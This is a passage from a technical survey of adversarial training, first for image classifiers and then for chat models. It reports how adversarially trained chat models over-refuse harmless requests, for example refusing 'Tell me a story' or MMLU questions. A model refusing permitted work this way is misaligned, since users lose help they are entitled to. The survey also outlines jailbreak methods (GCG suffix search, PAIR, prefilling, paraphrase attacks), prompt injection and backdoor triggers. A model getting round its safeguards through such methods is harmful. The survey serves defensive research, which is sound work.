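Early stopping also explains much of the apparent gain from newer methods. Pang and colleagues point out that the official TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. The PGD run used the same architecture and attack as the TRADES paper, and its best checkpoint was chosen on the test set.

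The TRADES loss may still improve robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues later trained a wide network with TRADES and with plain adversarial training, using matching settings and early stopping for both. TRADES scored 53.80% under AutoAttack and plain adversarial training scored 51.93%, though the latter had about two points higher clean accuracy.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether common remedies for overfitting could do better than early stopping. Two of these alter the training images: cutout blanks out a random patch, and mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. These are the robust accuracies of the ResNet-18, with each method at its best setting:

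| Addition to PGD training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping reaches 53.1% robust accuracy, and no other method in the table beats that when training runs to the end. Combining early stopping with another method adds at most half a percentage point, except for training with the extra images, which adds more than six. Stronger penalties stopped the decline only by making the network worse throughout training.

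### Why the worst case takes more data

A linear classifier shows why robustness might require more examples than clean accuracy. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. The learner estimates each mean by averaging over its training examples and uses the estimates as weights. An attacker can move every feature by 0.05.

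| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

With ten examples, the typical error in a weight is three times the true mean. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, so the average margin is 100, as it would be with the exact weights. But the attacker can reduce the margin by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors add up instead of cancelling. This reduction is 50 for the exact classifier and about 132 for the one trained on ten examples.

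This learner doesn't account for the attack, so the example doesn't show that every method needs more data. Rice and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues for the general claim that robust learning needs more data.

Deep networks show the expected gap between training and test robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images. They report that the gap in clean accuracy is always below ten points with ordinary training.

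A shortage of data explains why this gap is large, but not why test accuracy falls instead of levelling off. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

### Weight decay

Adversarial training is unusually sensitive to weight decay. Mądry and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0002, Wang, Ma and colleagues used 0.0001 in their FOSC experiments, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues compared the three values on a wide CIFAR-10 network, taking the best checkpoint each time:

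| Weight decay | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so tuning weight decay on clean images would give no reason to prefer any of these values. TRADES gained two to four points of accuracy under AutoAttack when Pang and colleagues raised its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005.

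They suggest that higher weight decay widens the margin between images and the decision boundary. A wider margin doesn't change how the network classifies a clean image already on the right side, but it can determine whether an attack pushes that image across. With less decay, the network also learned faster at first and started to overfit sooner. Stopping sooner isn't enough on its own, though, because a decay of 0.0005 still gave the best result when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began.

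Rice and colleagues' ordinary training already used a weight decay of 0.0005, so the poor result for the L2 penalty in their table is consistent with this. Too little decay is harmful, but more than the usual amount adds almost no benefit. The best value also depends on the network. With ELU and several other activation functions, 0.0005 made the network much worse, and Pang and colleagues used a tenth of that.

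In networks with batch normalisation, the learning rate may also be part of the explanation, because shrinking a layer's weights makes each later update larger relative to the weights.

The optimiser also affects how far robust accuracy falls. When Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SGD, robust accuracy fell from 45.81% at the best checkpoint to 41.73% at the last. With Muon it fell only from 43.86% to 43.68%, while clean accuracy rose by almost eight points. SGD therefore gives higher robust accuracy with early stopping and Muon without it, at least for this network and learning-rate schedule.

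### Averaging the weights

Pan's guard used a running average of the weights to recover a collapsing run. Such an average can also serve as the final model, while the optimiser keeps updating the current weights. Wang, Pang and colleagues keep 99.5% of the old average at each update, so the influence of any past set of weights halves about every 138 updates. Averaging cancels much of the weights' back-and-forth movement between minibatches, and it needs no extra forward or backward passes in training.

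In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack by six points and lowered clean accuracy by three. The benefit over a well-tuned network is probably smaller, since Pang and colleagues came within two points of the averaged network's AutoAttack accuracy using the same architecture without averaging.

Weight averaging may also make data augmentation effective. Most attempts to prevent robust overfitting with augmentation alone have failed, but Wang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Rebuffi and colleagues that augmentation improves robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging.

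### A worst-case step on the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu and colleagues, perturbs the weights as well as the images. It looks for weights whose robust loss stays low even after a small harmful change to them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i),\qquad \|v_\ell\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_\ell\|$$

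Each image has its own $\delta_i$, but all images share the same $v$, so the maximum over $v$ is outside the sum. The limit on $v$ is relative to the size of the weights in each layer $\ell$, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged. A fixed limit would treat the original and rescaled networks differently even though they compute the same function.

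One update goes as follows:

1. With the weights at $\theta$, run ten-step PGD to find the adversarial images.
2. Compute the weight gradient $g$ of the minibatch's average loss on those images, and move each layer uphill by $v_\ell=\gamma\|\theta_\ell\|\,g_\ell/\|g_\ell\|$.
3. Compute the weight gradient again on the same images, now at $\theta+v$.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take the ordinary step with the new gradient, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+v)$.

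Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses the same kind of two-stage update, usually on clean images. Ten-step training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes, and the second step in AWP adds one of each, an increase of about 9%. Wu and colleagues measured an increase of about 8%.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) favours flat regions of the loss. Suppose that the robust training loss is $0.10+100v^2$ near one set of weights and $0.12+v^2$ near another, where $v$ is the shift in the weights. Adversarial training alone favours the first because its loss is lower at $v=0$. If $v$ can be as large as 0.05, the worst nearby losses are 0.35 and 0.12, so AWP favours the second. The hope is that the loss on new images resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, in which case weights in a flat region should generalise better.

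Wu and colleagues found that the loss became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew, and that methods with flatter losses had smaller gaps. But a flat loss isn't enough for robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss but not the best test accuracy, because it reached only 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

AWP nearly eliminates the late decline. On CIFAR-100, plain training fell from 27.22% at its best to 20.82% at the end, while training with AWP went from 30.71% to 30.28%. On CIFAR-10 it also raised the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18, from 52.79% to 55.39%, which the weight penalties, cutout and mixup could not do by more than a fraction of a point. AutoAttack confirmed the gain on wide networks, again at the best checkpoints:

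| Training | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on additional data | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| TRADES with unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 3.1 points on the original data but by only 0.5 with unlabelled images, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. This fits the idea that AWP partly makes up for a lack of data. MART did worse than plain training here, although it had done much better in its own paper under weaker attacks.

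Random weight perturbations did not help. They flattened the loss only when they were at least 0.6 times as large as the weights, and at that size they damaged training. Wu and colleagues justify their method with a bound on test error that depends on the average effect of random perturbations. If that bound explained the method's benefit, random perturbations should have helped too.

### More images

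Extra images help more than any of these regularisers. Rice and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images from a larger collection, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch even late in training, so they still needed early stopping to reach the 59.8% they reported.

Generated images also help. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used 100 million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, and reached 66.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Wang, Pang and colleagues improved on this result by using a newer diffusion model with almost the same training procedure. The newer model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the improvement did not come from additional photographs.

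They kept the number of training steps fixed and filled 70% of each minibatch with generated images. For one wide network trained for 400 epochs, AutoAttack accuracy changed with the number of available images:

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
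| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears when the training set grows to about 500,000 images, ten times its original size. The architecture, the loss and the number of updates stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that a shortage of data causes the overfitting.

Training with generated images makes early stopping unnecessary and long training useful. Without them, a related network's robust accuracy ended slightly lower after 800 epochs than after 400. With 20 million generated images, its final robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. A larger network trained with 50 million reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

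The generated images have to be good. Training with one million images from a diffusion model gave 57.78% robust accuracy when the model used five steps per image, and 63.35% when it used 20.

Plentiful data also changes how useful some regularisers are. Cutout and four other augmentation methods did not improve on simple cropping and flipping. Raising the TRADES penalty $\beta$ beyond 5 no longer increased robustness, and lowering it from 5 to 2 reduced robust accuracy by only one point and raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, still added half a point.

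### Scaling up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss under attack with formulas such as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

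where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with TRADES), and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality.

Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, while the usual estimate for a language model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ words or word pieces is $6ND$. The count is higher because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in an image, and each image needs a ten-step attack.

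According to the fit, the best use of more compute is to increase the numbers of weights and images at about the same rate. The network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, which reached 70.69% robust accuracy, was therefore too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same compute on more than three times as many images, reached 71.59%. The largest run used over $10^{21}$ operations and 300 million different generated images, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time.

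Even this network used most of the supplements described above. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted the recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, which uses a TRADES loss ($\beta=5$), weight decay (0.0005), weight averaging and label smoothing (0.1), but not AWP. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is lower even at half the perturbation budget. For example, the PGD-trained transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reaches 56.12%.

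*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 preprint by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, claims a higher CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, 76.63% at 8/255, without adversarial training. The network is made of coupled oscillators and was pre-trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the oscillators start in random states, Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs, and they say the result isn't directly comparable with standard AutoAttack scores. Robustness dropped sharply when they changed the oscillators' dimension from two to four, although clean accuracy rose. They checked for gradient masking with gradient-free and transferred attacks, but the claim still needs independent testing because so many earlier defences have failed under later attacks.

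### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many as their largest run. This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks trained in one way, and a better method could have a different limit.

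Their second argument does not depend on the extrapolation. They showed people the 2,629 adversarial test images that had fooled their best network, and people classified only about 64% of them correctly. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image labelled "horse".

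Attacks on a very robust network with a budget of 8/255 evidently change some of these tiny images so much that the original label is wrong. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The only participants were three members of the research team, and GPT-4 served as a fourth classifier when they decided which images were invalid. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, and its close match with the formula may be partly luck. But if even a few per cent of the labels are wrong after the attack, a classifier that labels images as people do cannot score 100%. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also create invalid images, in which case adversarial training sometimes teaches the network the wrong answer.

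## Does the same procedure work for language models?

The earlier sections perturbed images by small amounts, such as 8/255 per pixel. Text has no such small steps, because a writer can replace a word but cannot shift it slightly. The usual substitute for language models perturbs the numbers that represent words inside the model, then updates the weights in the ordinary way. This makes chat models harder to trick into answering harmful requests and takes far less computation than searching over real texts. But the protection varies a lot between attacks, and many of the trained models also refuse harmless requests.

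### Searching over real texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it almost always ends at a point that is not any token's embedding, so the result does not correspond to text that anyone could type.

A search over real texts has to choose among separate tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard attack on chat models, uses gradients to guide this search. It still runs the model on hundreds of candidates at every step, so a full attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs.

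*HarmBench* (2024), a set of harmful requests and attacks for testing chat models, introduced a training method called R2D2 that puts a shortened GCG search inside the training loop. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Robustness improved against every attack tested, but much less against some than others. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

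In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the passes through the network needed to produce one adversarial example. R2D2's five search steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, while a ten-step PGD search on the embeddings takes 10 of each.

### Embedding perturbations as a regulariser

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) introduced the embedding step for classifiers of reviews and news articles. The method perturbs all the embeddings of a text together in a single Euclidean step. The network could otherwise make any fixed $\varepsilon$ harmless by learning embeddings with very large norms, so the method rescales them to have mean zero and variance one across the vocabulary.

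They used this only to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On film reviews, a virtual adversarial penalty reduced the error from 7.39% to 5.91%, and random noise of a similar size helped less.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to pre-trained language models in *FreeLB*. Like free adversarial training, FreeLB takes a weight gradient from every backward pass of the search. But it keeps the weights fixed during the search, averages these gradients over the $K$ steps and then makes one weight update. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

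Clean accuracy rose in both studies, whereas it usually falls in robust image classifiers. A likely reason is that the aim was different, since Miyato and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by accuracy on clean validation text and did not need it to be large enough to stop an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can produce embeddings that match no text. But limiting the size of the perturbation also rules out most text edits. If two tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41. For chat models with 7 billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues allow each embedding to move by only 0.05 to 0.075 times the average embedding length. That is too little to turn one token into the other, and perturbing existing embeddings cannot add a sentence. Each adversary can therefore produce inputs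 that the other cannot, so only experiments can show whether training against one protects against the other.

### An objective for a chat model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but prompts known as jailbreaks can get around the refusal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give a full objective for making refusals more robust. For each harmful request $x$, the training data contain a refusal $c$ and a harmful reply $r$. Let $h$ be the model's internal numbers for the request, either embeddings or the activations of a hidden layer. The inner step looks for a small change that produces the harmful reply:

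$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\Big\{-\log P_\theta(r\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(c\mid h+\delta)\big)\Big\}$$

The outer step then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{harmful}}\Big\{-\log P_\theta(c\mid h+\delta^*)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(r\mid h+\delta^*)\big)\Big\}+\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights of the original model, which stay frozen. One update goes as follows:

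1. Draw a batch of harmful requests and a batch of ordinary ones.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD on the internal numbers at the positions of the harmful request, but not at those of the reply.
3. Compute the first sum on the perturbed harmful requests and the second on the unperturbed ordinary ones.
4. Update the weights and discard the perturbations.

The inner step is targeted, so it searches for a perturbation that produces one particular bad reply, not the one that gives the highest training loss. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal and the harmful reply a probability of 0.01 each, so that the model mostly produces nonsense. Another gives the refusal 0.1 and the harmful reply 0.8. The outer loss is 4.62 for the first and 3.91 for the second, so an untargeted search would select the first. The targeted search selects the second, because its attack loss is 0.33, compared with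 4.62 for the first. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to this update, because $\delta^*$ does not maximise the outer loss. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

The second sum is necessary because a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, makes the first sum very small for any perturbation. The problem is worse if the training data contain only one refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same short apology for every harmful request.

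For the second sum, the program can either add $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ for good answers to ordinary requests or use the KL penalty above. The KL penalty compares two models' outputs on the same input, unlike the consistency penalties in image training, which compare one model's outputs on two inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL version generally preserved the model's ability better. They suggest that training on answers worse than the model's own can lower its quality, a problem the KL penalty avoids.

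The form of the first sum matters too. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues penalise $\log P_\theta(r)$ instead of the $-\log(1-P_\theta(r))$ in the formula above. Their term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by 4.6, but lowers $-\log(1-P_\theta(r))$ by only about 0.01. In early experiments their term dominated training and the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they made its gradient almost zero below a cut-off. They also tried $-\log(1-P_\theta(r))$, which is bounded below, and got a considerably worse balance between robustness and ability, so the better choice seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

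Their second method, CAPO, builds the comparison with the original model into the first sum and needs no ordinary requests. It measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful reply, then penalises the squared difference between that increase and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, so the odds should become about 7.4 times those of the original model. A larger increase raises the loss again, so training does not keep pushing the model towards more certain refusals.

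### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the activations of a hidden layer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that the internal state behind a failure may be easier to find than the input that causes it, so training can correct failures that nobody has triggered yet. They do not assume that an attacker can reach the hidden activations. Some perturbed states never arise from real inputs, so the program limits the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch.

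"Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training" applied untargeted perturbations to a model's hidden activations, a method called latent adversarial training (LAT). On ImageNet, LAT gave a better balance of clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks than perturbing the pixels did. The gain for a text classifier was only about 1%. With some settings, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan, or backdoor.

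Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with latent adversarial training (LAT) using targeted perturbations of four layers at once. Without knowing the triggers that made five models give harmful replies, they tried to remove the triggers' effect, and LAT succeeded on all five. For one model, the average harmlessness score with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 with LAT.

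*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) replaces the gradient search with a fixed kind of perturbation. It removes a feature of the hidden activations associated with refusal, and recomputes that feature every four training steps.

### Robustness, ability and computation

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests with several attacks that use real text. GCG adds a suffix, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The third column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

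| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| with CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| with CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| with CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

CAT protected both models well against GCG but hardly or not at all against PAIR. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-mini, though with no successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

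CAPO also worked with a one-step search. On a small Gemma model, it lowered the GCG attack's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. However, one-step training of image classifiers can collapse without warning, and testing against a single text attack is not enough to rule out the same failure here.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training, which uses no perturbations, with training that perturbs both embeddings and hidden layers. These are results for Llama-3-8B, where a prefilling attack supplies the start of the model's reply:

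| Training | MMLU | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With both perturbations | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, but only the perturbations helped against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing from CAPO without perturbations, which lowered GCG's success by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini. The inner step's contribution therefore depends on the training it is combined with.

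The combined training on Llama-2-7B took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. These counts imply that the combined training used about 730 times less computation than R2D2, but in practice Sheshadri and colleagues used only about 36 times fewer processor hours. Xhonneux and colleagues report that their two methods took at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

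### Refusing harmless requests

Standard ability tests can miss over-refusal because they often leave out chat formatting. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the comparable Zephyr-7B chat model, but it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in a test by Xhonneux and colleagues. When they put 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, R2D2 refused 308 of them, while Zephyr, without adversarial training, refused none.

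They trace much of this to how the requests are worded. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly short commands, and so were the harmless ones in their test. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded version of the same request. It had partly learned to recognise the grammar of the training set, which also makes its refusals of harmful requests less reliable.

### Does the protection carry over to real text?

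Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that the same procedure works for language models, partly because the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 across their trained models. These models were all versions of one Gemma model, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with four data points. GCG is also only one kind of attack.

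*MixAT* (2025) tested several trained models with seven attacks and counted a request as vulnerable if at least one succeeded. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and PAP is an attack that paraphrases the request. These are results for Zephyr-7B:

| Training | MMLU | XSTest answered | GCG success | PAP success | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
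| R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released model | 54.8% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| LAT with KL penalty | 55.4% | 93.2% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| LAT with ordinary data | 22.9% | 38.4% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 56.4% | 94.0% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The released CAT model resisted GCG, but PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests, compared with the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues had reported for CAT on Zephyr. Training on paraphrases had the opposite weakness, stopping paraphrases but not suffixes. LAT with ordinary data appeared more robust than CAT, but its MMLU score was no better than guessing among four options. *MixAT* retrained both LAT models, so poor settings may explain some of their weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves warn that LAT is hard to tune. On Llama-3-8B, a LAT model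 that others had released did better, with 40% of requests vulnerable.

MixAT first paraphrases the harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so it searches a small region around a real attack instead of around the original request. It left 15% of requests vulnerable, compared with 22.5% when training alternated between paraphrases and embedding perturbations without combining them. This comparison isn't neutral, because it comes from the paper that proposes MixAT, and most of the method's design choices were made on Zephyr. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT cut the share of XSTest requests answered from 98% to 40%.

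Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason for transfer. They study a simplified transformer without non-linear attention, which has to solve a regression problem from $N$ examples in its prompt. An attacker can change $M$ of these examples, each by at most $\rho$. After training with embedding perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, the error under this attack is at most of the order of

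$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

plus a constant, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound, so training in one space can limit the damage in the other. But the attacker in this model makes small continuous changes to the inputs, not changes of words. The effect can also be tiny. With $\sigma_{\min}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the budget in their experiments, the denominator rises from 1 to only 1.000006.

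The theory suggests that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on how much they vary. They tested it on 100 harmful requests. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary requests that a judging model prefers to those of an older model:

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
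| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT lowered GCG's success on every model, so some protection carries over. But answer quality fell far more than expected from the MMLU scores in the earlier studies. The evidence that the extra penalty helps is weak. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 where CAT used 0.5, and this difference alone could explain the better answers from Vicuna and Mistral. Raising the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 also had no consistent effect.

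*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding perturbations but gives harder adversarial examples more weight in the average. The reweighting doesn't bring the perturbations any closer to real text.

The procedure failed to transfer in a recent test on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is processing for a user. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer replies that ignore such instructions. Training on a fixed set of written injections left an attack success rate of 1.8%. Inserting ten embeddings that the inner step could optimise gave higher rates, between 2.2% and 7.0% across six configurations. The paper's own method, also called SecPO, made the model harder to attack than ordinary preference training did. After about 30 steps, a search for optimised injections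 rarely found one that worked.
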